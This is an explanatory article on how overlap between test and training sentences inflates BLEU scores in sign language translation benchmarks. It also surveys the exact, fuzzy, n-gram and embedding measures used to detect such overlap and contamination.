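# How overlap between test and training sentences affects benchmark scores in machine translation

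## Translation datasets, BLEU scores and repeated sentences

A machine translation system learns from sentences that people have already translated, usually thousands or millions of them. To test the system, researchers hold some of these sentences back, have the system translate them and compare its output with the human translations. This only tests translation if the held-back sentences are new to the system. In some standard datasets, a fair number of the test sentences have the same or a very similar sentence in the training data, and a system can score well on these by recalling the translation it was trained on.

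Alkain, Núñez-Marcos and colleagues (2026), in *Critical analysis of datasets for sign language translation*, tested a well-known model called GFSLT-VLP on three datasets, with a separately trained copy for each. On BLEU, the usual 0 to 100 score for translation, it got 20.27 on PHOENIX14T, 10.98 on CSL-Daily and 4.3 on LSE-Health. Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, ran other released copies of the model on the first two datasets and got 22.2 and 10.9, so the gap between them is not specific to one laboratory's set-up. The model may be twice as good at German Sign Language (PHOENIX14T) as at Chinese Sign Language (CSL-Daily), but the scores alone can't establish that, because they also depend on what the datasets contain and what BLEU counts.

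### Parallel datasets, splits and references

A parallel dataset pairs source items with their translations. The source items are sentences in text translation and video clips in sign language translation. Researchers divide the dataset into three parts, and this division is called the split. They train the model on the training part and use the development part to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They hold back the test part until the end, then use it to compute the published score.

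The human translation of a test item is its reference translation. Most test sets have one reference per item, although almost any sentence has many good translations. The number of references alone can change a BLEU score by several points. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the same output from one English–Finnish system against one reference and then against two, and the score rose from 22.04 to 25.25.

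### Sign language translation and why its datasets are small

Sign language translation turns a video of someone signing into text in a spoken language. Sign languages have their own grammar and don't follow the surrounding spoken language word for word. Ni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* that signers use the hands, face, gaze and posture together, and that most sign languages have no standard written form. Annotators therefore often write glosses, which are written labels for individual signs, usually words borrowed from the spoken language. A sequence of glosses is very different from a translation. Ranum and colleagues counted 4,264 glosses and 7,816 German words in the PHOENIX14T test set, with 57 prepositions and similar words among the glosses and 1,155 in the German. Some systems train on glosses as an intermediate step between video and text,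 while gloss-free systems such as GFSLT-VLP do not use them.

Sign language translation datasets are tiny compared with those for text translation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Sign Language Translation with Monolingual Data by Sign Back-Translation*, compare the 77 million English–German sentence pairs in a standard news translation task with fewer than 9,000 pairs for German Sign Language. Alkain and colleagues explain that annotators must be fluent signers, which rules out ordinary crowd-work platforms, and that the work takes far longer than annotating speech or text. Glossing slows it further because there are no agreed criteria for what a gloss should be. Recordings also raise privacy problems because they must show the signer's face, which is recognisable. Much larger collections from television and the web now exist, including one with 1.2 million segments of British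 Sign Language, but most published comparisons still use PHOENIX14T and CSL-Daily.

| | PHOENIX14T | CSL-Daily | LSE-Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language | German | Chinese | Spanish |
| Text | German | Chinese | Spanish |
| Subject | television weather forecasts | daily life, such as school, shopping and medical care | health information |
| Translated clips | 8,257 | 20,654 | 7,738 |
| Hours of video | about 11 | about 23 | about 11 |
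| Signers | 9 | 10 | 10 |

PHOENIX14T comes from real weather broadcasts, with 7,096 clips for training, 519 for development and 642 for testing. Presenters use much the same words every evening to open and close the forecast and to announce the next day's date. The dataset is split by forecast segment, so these stock phrases appear in both the training and test data.

Zhou and colleagues recorded CSL-Daily in a studio, with 18,401 clips for training, 1,077 for development and 1,176 for testing. Sign language specialists collected the sentences, mostly from textbooks and test material. One senior signer recorded each sentence, and one or two others then signed it again, so there are many more clips than sentences. The training clips cover only 6,598 distinct sentences, and the test clips cover 798.

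The new dataset, LSE-Health, contains 273 videos by seven deaf and three hearing signers, according to its published record, *LSE-Health-UVigo* (2023). A professional interpreter adapted the Spanish text to follow the signing as closely as possible and divided it into phrases or, sometimes, smaller fragments. The annotators labelled only 105 different signs, so Alkain and colleagues could test only a gloss-free model on it.

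That study wrongly describes benchmark splits of this sort as signer-independent, meaning that nobody who signs in the test videos also signs in the training videos. *Rethinking Sign Language Translation* (Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard splits of PHOENIX14T and CSL-Daily have the same signers in training and test, so a model may have been trained on both the signer and the sentence in a test video.

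### How BLEU arrives at a number

BLEU compares short runs of words in the system's output with runs of words in the reference. The usual version, BLEU-4, looks at single words and at sequences of two, three and four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the precision for sequences of $n$ words, meaning the share of those sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. The weights $w_n$ are normally ¼ each, which makes the exponential part the fourth root of $p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4$. BP is the brevity penalty. With $c$ for the length of the output and $r$ for the length of the reference,

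$$\text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

The penalty is 1, and so changes nothing, unless the output is shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the final score by 100.

Alkain and colleagues quote this test sentence from PHOENIX14T: *der wind weht schwach bis mäßig am meer auch frisch*. It means that the wind will be weak to moderate, and fresh in places by the sea. The training set has nearly the same sentence, with *an der see* in place of *am meer*. Both phrases mean "at the sea". Suppose a system shown the test video produces the training sentence.

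| Sequence length | In the output | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 11 | 8 | 0.727 |
| 2 words | 10 | 6 | 0.600 |
| 3 words | 9 | 4 | 0.444 |
| 4 words | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |

The word *der* occurs twice in the output and once in the reference, so it counts as one match. The output has eleven words and the reference has ten, so there is no brevity penalty. The product of the four precisions is 0.0727, and its fourth root is 0.519, which gives a BLEU score of 51.9.

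The brevity penalty keeps a system from scoring high by outputting only a few words that are likely to be correct. If the output were the first six words of the ten-word reference, every precision would be 1, but the penalty would be $e^{1-10/6} = 0.513$ and the score 51.3.

A BLEU score also depends on how the scoring software splits text into words. Post found that common ways of doing this changed the score of identical output by as much as 1.8 points, more than the improvement many papers report.

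### Why a memorised sentence earns more than a paraphrase

The example above is a sentence BLEU, the score of a single sentence. Published scores are nearly always corpus BLEU. Papineni et al. (2002), who introduced the measure, add up the matches over the whole test set and divide by the total number of sequences in the output before taking the fourth root. Long sentences therefore weigh more than short ones, and corpus BLEU is not the average of the sentence scores.

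Sentence BLEU gives a score of zero to any output that has no four-word sequence in common with its reference, however good the translation, because $p_4$ is then zero. For example, a fair German paraphrase of the wind sentence is *es gibt schwachen bis mäßigen wind an den küsten ist er zeitweise frisch* ("there is a light to moderate wind, on the coasts it is at times fresh"). It shares three words with the reference but no two-word sequence. Its score is 0, or about 4 if the software applies smoothing, a common fix that replaces the zeros with small fractions.

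Artiaga and colleagues give a real example from GFSLT-VLP. The reference announces the forecast for Sunday the twenty-seventh of March, and the system produced the forecast for Wednesday the twenty-sixth of November. It got the standard wording right but the weekday, day and month wrong. By the same calculation, this output scores 53.7, slightly more than the wind sentence, which had all the information right.

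Adding up over a corpus softens the zeros, but it doesn't remove the imbalance, because four-word matches are scarce in weak output and a copied sentence is full of them. Some invented but realistic numbers make the point. Take nine test sentences of ten words each, with ten-word outputs. Between them the outputs match 45 of 90 words, 18 of 81 pairs, 9 of 72 triples and 3 of 63 four-word sequences. Corpus BLEU is 16.0. Now add a tenth sentence:

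- If the system reproduces it verbatim from memory, the score rises to 26.6, and this one sentence supplies seven of the ten four-word matches in the test set.
- If the system gives a correct paraphrase that shares four single words with the reference and nothing longer, the score falls to 14.7.

So a correct translation can lower the score of the test set it belongs to.

BLEU also falls when the output of real systems is reworded. Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, had a language model reword the PHOENIX14T outputs of four translation systems and scored them again. BLEU fell by more than half for all four. For the strongest system, TwoStream-SLT, it fell from 28.2 to 12.7, while BLEURT, a learned score that tracks meaning more than wording, rose slightly from 0.597 to 0.604. Human paraphrases also get low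 BLEU scores. Ranum and colleagues took a set of German news sentences for which people had written several equally faithful versions and scored the versions against one another. On average, they scored only 16.5 BLEU points higher than unrelated sentences. In the PHOENIX14T test set, the 31 references that also occur word for word in training had an average sentence BLEU of 52.5 across six systems, compared with 21.4 for the rest. Some of that difference may be due to length rather than recall, since the repeated sentences also tend to be short.

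### Four kinds of overlap

Overlap means that test sentences repeat or closely resemble training sentences. Contamination is a narrower term, for when the training data contains actual test items, both source and translation. People often use the two words interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion about what a high score is evidence of.

| What recurs in training | Example | Contamination? |
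|---|---|---|
| The source and its translation | the same video clip, with the same German sentence, in both parts | yes |
| The translation, with a different source | two clips from different evenings, both translated "good evening, dear viewers" | no |
| Most of the wording (a near-duplicate) | the two wind sentences, *am meer* and *an der see* | no |
| The meaning, in other words | the wind sentence and its paraphrase | no |

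In text translation, when a test source sentence also appears in the training data, its translation usually does too. In sign language translation, the source is a video, and two performances of the same sentence are never the same recording, so the model still has to get from a new video to the right words. For this reason, Alkain and colleagues decline to call the repeats in PHOENIX14T contamination, though about 5% of its test references occur verbatim in training. That seems right as a definition, but the repeats can still raise scores, because a model that has memorised a stock greeting needs very little information from the video to produce it in full and get full marks.

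Contamination is a mistake in preparing the data, and removing the leaked items fixes it. Recurring text, by contrast, may accurately reflect how weather presenters talk, and a model that knows the phrases is useful for translating weather forecasts. Readers go wrong when they take the score as a measure of how well the model understands signing in general.

The amount of repeated text depends on the split as well as the dataset. In CSL-Daily's standard split, few test sentences closely repeat training sentences, but when Artiaga and colleagues divided the same clips by signer, nearly every test sentence also appeared in training, signed by someone else.

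Overlap is hardest to detect when test and training sentences share a meaning but use different words, because comparing strings of characters will miss it. This kind of overlap is also the least likely to inflate BLEU, because a model that reproduces the training version gets almost no credit for it.

### Other reasons for a gap between two scores

Overlap is only one possible explanation for scores of 20, 11 and 4. Each dataset pairs a different sign language with a different written language, and some may be harder to translate than others. A model may also have had too little training data, although CSL-Daily has more than twice as many training clips as PHOENIX14T and about half the score. Some text may be easier to translate whether or not it is repeated. *SLU-2K* (2026), a benchmark that uses questions to test a translation's content regardless of its wording, reports that one system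 scored 75% on PHOENIX14T and 57% on CSL-Daily, and attributes the difference to PHOENIX14T's narrow subject, weather. Differences in scoring may also contribute, because BLEU counts characters for Chinese and words for German. Ranum and colleagues found that a mismatch in spacing between output and reference was enough to reduce the CSL-Daily score to zero.

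## Measuring how similar a test sentence is to the training data

To check a dataset for overlap, researchers compare each test sentence with the training data and score the closest match. Some measures look for identical text, while others look for the same meaning in different words. A strict measure misses sentences that a system could still have memorised, while a loose one includes sentences that only share a subject. The two wind sentences from PHOENIX14T, one with *am meer* and the other with *an der see*, are a useful test pair because common measures score their similarity anywhere from 31 to 91 out of 100.

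### Exact match

The strictest measure counts a test sentence as overlapping only if the same string occurs in the training set. This check takes very little computation because a program stores the training sentences in a hash table, which finds an entry without searching through the rest, and looks up each test sentence once.

Trivial differences cause most matching errors. Differences in capitalisation, punctuation or spacing prevent a match, as do differences in encoding. Unicode can encode *ä*, for example, as one character or as an *a* followed by a separate pair of dots, and the two look the same on screen. Researchers therefore normalise the text first, usually by lower-casing it, removing punctuation and extra spaces, and converting everything to one Unicode form. Removing punctuation can also create false matches, because "1.5 metres of snow" and "15 metres of snow" become the same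 string.

Normalising matters for looser measures too. RapidFuzz, a free library for comparing strings, has not lower-cased text by default since version 3.0. Without lower-casing, "this is a word" and "THIS IS A WORD" share only their three spaces and score 21 out of 100 instead of 100.

### Character similarity and training-likeness

Alkain and colleagues measured overlap with a RapidFuzz function called fuzz.ratio. It finds the smallest number of single-character insertions and deletions that turn one string into the other, and sets this number, $d$, against the combined length of the two strings:

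$$\text{ratio}(a,b) = 100\left(1-\frac{d}{|a|+|b|}\right) = 100\cdot\frac{2L}{|a|+|b|}$$

$L$ is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that occurs in both strings in the same order, with gaps allowed. $L$ is easy to compute by hand for the wind sentences because they begin and end the same way.

| Part | Test sentence | Training sentence | Characters in common |
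|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | *der wind weht schwach bis mäßig a* (33) | the same (33) | 33 |
| Middle | *m meer* (6) | *n der see* (9) | 3: the space and two *e*s |
| End, with the space before it | *auch frisch* (12) | the same (12) | 12 |
| Total | 51 | 54 | 48 |

The score is 2 × 48 / 105, or 91.4. Counting edits gives the same answer: three deletions and six insertions make nine edits, and 1 − 9/105 is 0.914. The better-known Levenshtein distance also counts replacing one character with another as a single edit. That reduces the total to six edits, and dividing by the longer length gives a score of 1 − 6/54, or 88.9. Scores can't be reproduced exactly if a paper reports "edit distance" without naming the formula.

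The training-likeness of a test sentence $s$ is its highest similarity to any sentence $t$ in the training set $T$:

$$\text{training-likeness}(s)=\max_{t\in T}\ \text{sim}(s,t)$$

One closely matching training sentence is enough for a high score. Alkain and colleagues give four PHOENIX14T test sentences with their nearest training sentences, shown here in English. The last column gives the sentence BLEU that a system would get by outputting the German training sentence.

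| Test sentence | Nearest training sentence | Training-likeness | BLEU for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will snow again above 300 metres, mostly in the afternoon, heavily from Saarland up to Berlin | It may get slippery; above 300 metres we expect snow in the low mountains tonight | 58.1 | 12.1 |
| Tonight rain will spread from the north-west into the centre | The thunderstorms will spread from the south-west tonight | 66.7 | 31.1 |
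| On Friday it will be pleasant at first in the south-west | During the day it will be mostly pleasant in the west and north-west | 74.3 | 0 |
| The wind blows light to moderate, also fresh at the sea | The same, with the other phrase for "at the sea" | 91.4 | 51.9 |

The pleasant-weather pair is more similar at the character level than the rain pair, but copying gains no BLEU because the differences are spread through the sentence and leave no run of four words unchanged. The rain pair shares the phrase *breiten sich heute nacht von* ("spread tonight from"). Training-likeness in the middle of the range is therefore a poor guide to how much BLEU a system could gain by copying a particular sentence, though it is a much better guide near 100.

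Character similarity also does not measure meaning. *morgen regnet es* ("it will rain tomorrow") and *morgen regnet es nicht* ("it will not rain tomorrow") score 84, while a paraphrase can score far lower. Alkain and colleagues accept this limitation because they were looking for memorised wording.

The choice of function matters as much as the choice of library. With fuzz.ratio, *guten abend* and *guten abend liebe zuschauer* ("good evening, dear viewers") score 58. The RapidFuzz documentation also describes partial_ratio, which compares the shorter string with the best-fitting part of the longer one, and token_set_ratio, which gives 100 whenever all the words of one string occur in the other. Both give this pair 100. They are good for finding a stock greeting inside a longer sentence, but they also give a two-word test sentence a score of 100 against any training sentence that contains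 it.

Checking a small dataset this way is fast. The 642 test sentences and 7,096 training sentences of PHOENIX14T make 4.6 million pairs. The textbook method fills in a table with one cell for every pair of characters, which is 2,754 cells for the wind sentences. If one string has no more than 64 characters, RapidFuzz takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the other. At a million comparisons a second, comparing all 4.6 million pairs would take about five seconds. Comparing the same test set with a billion web sentences would take more than a week.

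### Fuzzy matches in translation memories

Professional translators have long used a version of this measure. A translation memory is a database of earlier translations, and the software searches it for sentences similar to the one the translator is working on. It usually counts edits in whole words:

$$\text{fuzzy match}(a,b)=1-\frac{\text{word edits}}{\max(\text{words in } a,\ \text{words in } b)}$$

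The wind sentences have ten and eleven words. Replacing *am* with *an* and *meer* with *der*, then inserting *see*, makes three edits, so the score is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. *Am* and *an* differ by one letter, but replacing one with the other counts as a whole-word edit.

Nieminen, Tiedemann and Virpioja (2025), in *Incorporating Target Fuzzy Matches into Neural Fuzzy Repair*, used this kind of score to find similar sentences within a training set of five million English–Finnish pairs. Comparing each sentence with all the others would take 25 trillion comparisons, so they first searched for candidates using a suffix array. This is a sorted index of every position in the text, in which a word sequence can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. They calculated edit distance only for the sentences this search found. This is faster, but any sentence the search misses never gets a score.

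Misleading matches typically come from templates. The web data in this study had hundreds of sentences of the form "You can fly from [X] to [Y] indirect via [Z]". Two of these sentences have a similarity score of 0.7 even when all three cities differ and they therefore describe different routes.

### Shared word sequences

Developers of large language models mostly look for shared n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). They can index the sequences once and look them up quickly. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the published procedures for nine model releases, which used sequences of 10 to 20 tokens, most often 13.

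A filter that looks for matching sequences of a fixed length, such as 13 tokens, suits long exam questions better than short sentences. A ten-token sentence contains no 13-token sequence, so the filter can't flag it even if the training data has an exact copy. This is a serious problem for PHOENIX14T, where the repeated sentences are often short greetings and closings.

Other rules give each test item a score. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them. One measure finds every stretch of at least eight tokens that also occurs in the training data, extends each stretch as far as the match continues, and reports the share of the item's tokens covered. The paper's own measure, longest-match, counts only the longest stretch. If a new 30-token sentence contains three common eight-token phrases, each from a different web page, counting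 all the stretches gives 80%, while counting only the longest gives 27%. The lower score is more sensible because the sentence as a whole has not been published before. Both measures can allow a few mismatched tokens inside a stretch.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) applied the longest-match method to translation test sets. They searched for matching eight-token sequences, extended the matches in both directions and flagged a test item if its longest match covered more than 70% of its tokens. They took the 70% threshold from an earlier language-model paper for practical reasons, so it is a convention and not specific to translation.

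The wind sentence would probably not be flagged. The longest run it shares with the training sentence is *der wind weht schwach bis mäßig*, which is six of ten words, or 60%. With one token per word, the search wouldn't find this run because it is shorter than eight tokens. The position of the difference matters a great deal. If only the last word of a 15-word sentence differs, the longest match covers 93% of the sentence, but if only the middle word differs, it covers 47%, and seven words are again too few for an eight-token search to find.

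### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

Jaccard similarity treats each text as a set of words or short word sequences, and divides the number of items in both sets by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The wind sentences share eight of their twelve distinct words, so $J$ is 0.67. With two-word sequences it falls to 6/13, or 0.46, and with three-word sequences to 4/13, or 0.31. Unlike single words, longer sequences capture word order, but they also make $J$ drop sharply after small changes to short sentences. Replacing one word in the middle of a ten-word sentence lowers the three-word figure from 1 to 0.45.

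Jaccard similarity is attractive because a method called MinHash can estimate it without comparing the full texts. A hash function gives every word or sequence an arbitrary but fixed number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every distinct item in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the texts' smallest numbers match only when that item is in both, so the probability of a match is exactly $J$. Repeating this with 128 hash functions gives each text a signature of 128 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates $J$ to within about 0.04.

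To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, the program can split each one into, say, 16 bands of eight numbers and compare only texts that match completely on at least one band. A pair with similarity $J$ has a $1-(1-J^8)^{16}$ chance of being compared. That is 95% for a pair with a similarity of 0.8, 47% for the wind sentences if the sets contain single words, and 3% if they contain two-word sequences. The method works well for removing copied web pages from billions of documents, but it misses too many similar sentences, and a test set of a few hundred sentences usually doesn't need it.

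### Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely they agree:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Unlike the string measures, it can match paraphrases that have no words in common, or sentences in two languages if the embedding model covers both.

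Turning sentences into vectors is slow because a neural network has to process all the text. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight H100 chips, which are high-end AI processors, to process 260 gigabytes. Comparing the vectors is faster, and indexes can speed it up further.

Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings tends to overrate the similarity of texts on the same subject. In a weather dataset, sentences about rain in the north and rain in the south will usually score as similar, and so will forecasts for Sunday and Wednesday. The scale of the scores also depends on the embedding model, so a threshold that works for one model may be useless for another.

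### Duplicates that word-sequence filters miss

Spiesberger and colleagues aim to measure semantic duplicates, which the usual filters miss, in benchmarks of programming tasks and logic puzzles rather than translations. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that shares the core of a test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They call training on such items soft contamination. For example, one test item asks for a Python function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate in the training data is a function that does the same in another programming language.

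One study used Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. The researchers computed embeddings for a random 1% of its pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages, then measured the cosine similarity between each piece of data and each benchmark item. For two programming benchmarks, they took 100 high-scoring candidates per item from each of five training datasets and had another language model judge whether they were duplicates. Every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The researchers also ran the usual filters on the confirmed duplicates.

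| Filter | Share of CodeForces duplicates removed | Share of MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 13-token sequence, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Shared 50-character string, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash at a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, plus a 13-token check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Every filter tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The judge was fairly reliable. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. It missed up to 30% of the pairs in which the test item was a special case of the training item, so the true number of duplicates is probably higher than its count.

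Cosine similarity alone would not have been enough to identify duplicates. Fewer than 1% of pairs scoring below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60 to 85% of pairs above 0.8, so many high-scoring pairs were only related. The closest match was a duplicate for just 28% of CodeForces items, but the figure rose to 76% when the judge saw the top 100 matches. Taking the maximum over the training set works well for string similarity, where the closest string is by definition the one of interest, but with embeddings it is better to inspect a list of matches.

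These percentages don't apply to translation. In 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP ones, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm. Translation tests have no real counterpart to this. Ordinary paraphrases in the same language made up 10% and 19%. In any kind of text, though, a filter that looks for long runs of identical tokens can't detect a paraphrase.

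To test whether duplicates raise scores, the researchers took half of the 250 murder mysteries in the MuSR benchmark, had a model write new stories around the same clues and solutions, and trained Olmo 3 further on these. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both the duplicated half and the other half. Training on non-duplicate texts with high cosine similarity left accuracy between 65% and 69%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on rewritten versions barely helped, and training on the most heavily rewritten ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

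They also tried a dose they consider realistic, four duplicates of each mystery per 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on mysteries without duplicates than the same models trained on clean data. However, the dose seems high, because it comes from MBPP, whose elementary exercises are very common, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The training data also included duplicates of all 125 mysteries at once, and together these made up 5% of the examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth pass.

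The study also found that at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set appeared word for word in Olmo 3's training data, in a collection used for the last stage of training. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected this. An exact-match search of every training file would have found these copies in minutes, so it is worth running first, even when more sophisticated checks will follow.

### Which side, which sentences and which threshold

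In text translation, a check can compare source sentences, reference translations or both. Kocyigit and colleagues searched the two sides separately and flagged a test item if either side passed a 70% threshold. They flagged about 10% of their test items, but only a small fraction of these matched on both sides. Those were mostly commonplace sentences, such as "For more information see our Privacy Policy" and "I give this book 10 stars!" Many people have written and translated sentences like these independently, so a match on both sides doesn't prove that the test set leaked.

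Similar sources often have quite different translations, so measuring similarity on one side can't replace measuring it on the other. In sign language translation, the sources are videos, which are hard to compare. Alkain and colleagues tried to build a system that finds the training video closest in meaning to a test video, but didn't succeed. Researchers compare the written translations instead, which shows whether a system could have memorised the sentence but not whether it had seen similar signing in training.

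Overlap also depends on whether the check counts distinct sentences or every instance. Suppose a test set has 100 clips, ten of which have the same greeting as their translation, and only the greeting occurs in training. Overlap is 10% by clips and about 1% by distinct sentences. Clips are the right unit for explaining a score, because BLEU is computed over all of them. Distinct sentences are better for describing how varied the text is. Repeats in the training data don't affect training-likeness, since the maximum similarity is the same for one copy or fifty, but a model is more likely to memorise a sentence that appears fifty times.

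The same issue affects the 10% figure. Based on the numbers that Kocyigit and colleagues report, the filter removed 7% of the items from the translation task of WMT 2023, a machine translation conference, and 30% of those from FLORES, a multilingual test set. The FLORES part had 3,036 items because its 1,012 sentences were counted once for each of three languages, so an English sentence that matches the training data can count three times. Nieminen and colleagues found fuzzy matches for only 72 of the 1,012 FLORES sentences, or 7%, even though they accepted match scores as low as 0.5. They searched collections of translations, whereas Kocyigit and colleagues mainly searched general web text. An overlap rate depends on the training set as well as the test set, so it means little unless the training set is specified.

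Thresholds can change the answer completely, as the wind sentences show.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | A cut-off in use | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | none | identical text | no |
| fuzz.ratio | 91 | none agreed | depends on the cut-off |
| Word-level fuzzy match | 73 | 50 (Nieminen and colleagues) | yes |
| Longest shared run of words | 60 | 70 (Kocyigit and colleagues) | no |
| Jaccard, single words | 67 | 80 (tested by Spiesberger and colleagues) | no |
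| Jaccard, three-word sequences | 31 | 80 (the same) | no |

The choice of minimum score affects the total number of matches just as much. Nieminen and colleagues compared English source sentences and retrieved 9.7 million matches with a score of at least 0.5. Raising the minimum to 0.7 would leave 4.2 million, and raising it to 0.9 would leave 1.1 million. The scores have no natural gap that would make one of these minimums the obvious choice. Plotting all the scores, as Alkain and colleagues do, avoids the need to choose one.

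### Comparing datasets of different sizes and languages

A test sentence's highest similarity to any training sentence can only stay the same or go up when the training set grows. Suppose that each training sentence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of closely resembling a given test sentence. The probability that at least one does is 51% with 7,096 training sentences and 84% with 18,400, even though the text is no more repetitive.

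For this reason, a larger training set should make test sentences more training-like. It therefore can't explain why CSL-Daily's test sentences are less training-like than those of PHOENIX14T, although Alkain and colleagues suggest it does. Their other explanation, that CSL-Daily covers a broader range of topics, is plausible. Repeated recordings of the same sentences also make CSL-Daily's training set look larger than it is. With its 6,598 distinct training sentences, the probability in the same example would be only 48%. To compare datasets fairly, one can draw the same number of distinct sentences from each training set, calculate the training-likeness, and average over several draws.

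The language and script also affect the scale. German uses about 30 letters, so any two German sentences will share many of them in the same order by chance. *heute regnet es* ("it's raining today") and *morgen scheint die sonne* ("the sun will shine tomorrow") have no word in common but score 41 with fuzz.ratio. Chinese has thousands of characters, so chance matches are rarer. The equivalent sentences 今天下雨 and 明天出太阳 have only 天 ("day") in common and score 22. If the file has spaces between all the characters, as some versions of Chinese datasets do, the spaces match and the score rises to 50.

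Word-level measures produce fewer exact matches in languages with many word endings, because the same word takes many forms. Nieminen and colleagues found a match of at least 0.5 for 48% of the English sentences in their training set and 40% of the Finnish translations of those sentences.

Alkain and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable across datasets, but still rank the three datasets by average training-likeness: 78.2 for PHOENIX14T, 63.5 for LSE-Health and 46.7 for CSL-Daily. PHOENIX14T and LSE-Health have similar numbers of clips and both use the Latin alphabet, so the difference between them is probably real. Some of the gap between these two and CSL-Daily must come from the difference in script. A simple correction is to score random pairs of unrelated sentences in each language and measure how far the test sentences score above that baseline. Sorting the test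 sentences within a single dataset from least to most training-like needs no such correction, because the language and the training set are the same for every sentence. However, short sentences are still more likely than long ones to have close matches.

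## Scores broken down by similarity in three sign language datasets

Alkain and colleagues sorted the test sentences of PHOENIX14T, CSL-Daily and LSE-Health by similarity to the training data and scored the models on each part separately. GFSLT-VLP got 56.0 BLEU on the most similar quarter of the PHOENIX14T test set and 4.6 on the least similar quarter.

They had good reason to check PHOENIX14T, which has by far the most citations of the 36 public sign language datasets they list, with 967 by October 2025 against 336 for the runner-up. Their procedure would work for any translation dataset. They first measure how similar the reference translations are to the training text, then measure the model's outputs the same way, and only then break down BLEU by similarity. The first measurement describes the dataset regardless of the model, and the second shows whether a particular model falls back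 on its training text.

### How training-like the references are

PHOENIX14T's references are the most similar to the training sentences, with an average score of 78.2, but the spread of scores is more informative than the average. PHOENIX14T's scores are spread widely, with a low peak, many sentences between that peak and 100, and a separate spike at 100 for exact matches. LSE-Health's scores are closer together, and few are high. CSL-Daily has the narrowest peak and the fewest high scores.

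Exact repeats are only a small part of the overlap. They make up 31 of PHOENIX14T's 642 references, and Rao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SignRAG*, found only two among the 1,176 in CSL-Daily. *ADAT novel time-series-aware adaptive transformer architecture for sign language translation* concludes that PHOENIX14T is varied because 97% of its sentences are unique. The average similarity can still be 78 because most of the repetition is in phrases and sentence patterns, with only the region, day or temperature changed.

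Weather forecasts repeat because, besides the greeting and the date, a presenter has to cover cloud, rain, wind and temperature for the same few regions every evening. Ranum and colleagues counted 1,001 different words in the PHOENIX14T test references, and all but 59 of them also occur in training. Those 59 make up less than 1% of the running text. *SLU-2K* adds that PHOENIX14T's sentences are probably more regular in their syntax than CSL-Daily's. Text preparation also adds a little repetition, because the German references have no capital letters, punctuation or digits, so sentences that differed only by a comma become identical.

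Zhou and colleagues took most of CSL-Daily's sentences from textbooks and test material, which are unlikely to repeat a sentence. The standard split also keeps nearly all the test sentences out of the training set. Because each sentence was recorded more than once, splitting the clips at random would have put many sentences in both sets.

### How training-like the outputs are

The two models that Alkain and colleagues tested get very different amounts of help with the signing. *Gloss-free Sign Language Translation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how GFSLT-VLP learns in two stages. In the first, it learns to match each training video with its sentence, while its text decoder, which later writes the translations, learns to restore masked words in the same sentences. In the second, the model learns to translate, choosing each word based on the video and the words it has already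 produced.

The first stage trains the decoder to complete the training sentences before it translates any videos. This stage can't be the main source of the model's score, because a version without it got 19.66 on PHOENIX14T, against 21.44 for the full model. But with only 7,096 training sentences, it looks like an easy way to memorise text.

*Two-Stream Network for Sign Language Recognition and Translation* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2022) describes TwoStream-SLT, the gloss-based model. One half of the model processes the raw video, and the other processes the positions of 79 points on the hands, face and upper body, which separate software locates in every frame. Both halves learn to predict the sequence of glosses, and a translation network turns the result into sentences. Training on glosses directly teaches the model to tell individual signs apart, whereas GFSLT-VLP is trained only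 on whole videos paired with whole sentences.

Alkain and colleagues trained GFSLT-VLP on PHOENIX14T and came within about a point of its published score. For GFSLT-VLP on CSL-Daily, and for TwoStream-SLT throughout, they used the developers' released weights. They then calculated the training-likeness of every output, as they had for the references. A perfect model's outputs would score the same as the references. If the outputs are clearly more training-like, the model is replacing what the signer said with something closer to its training text.

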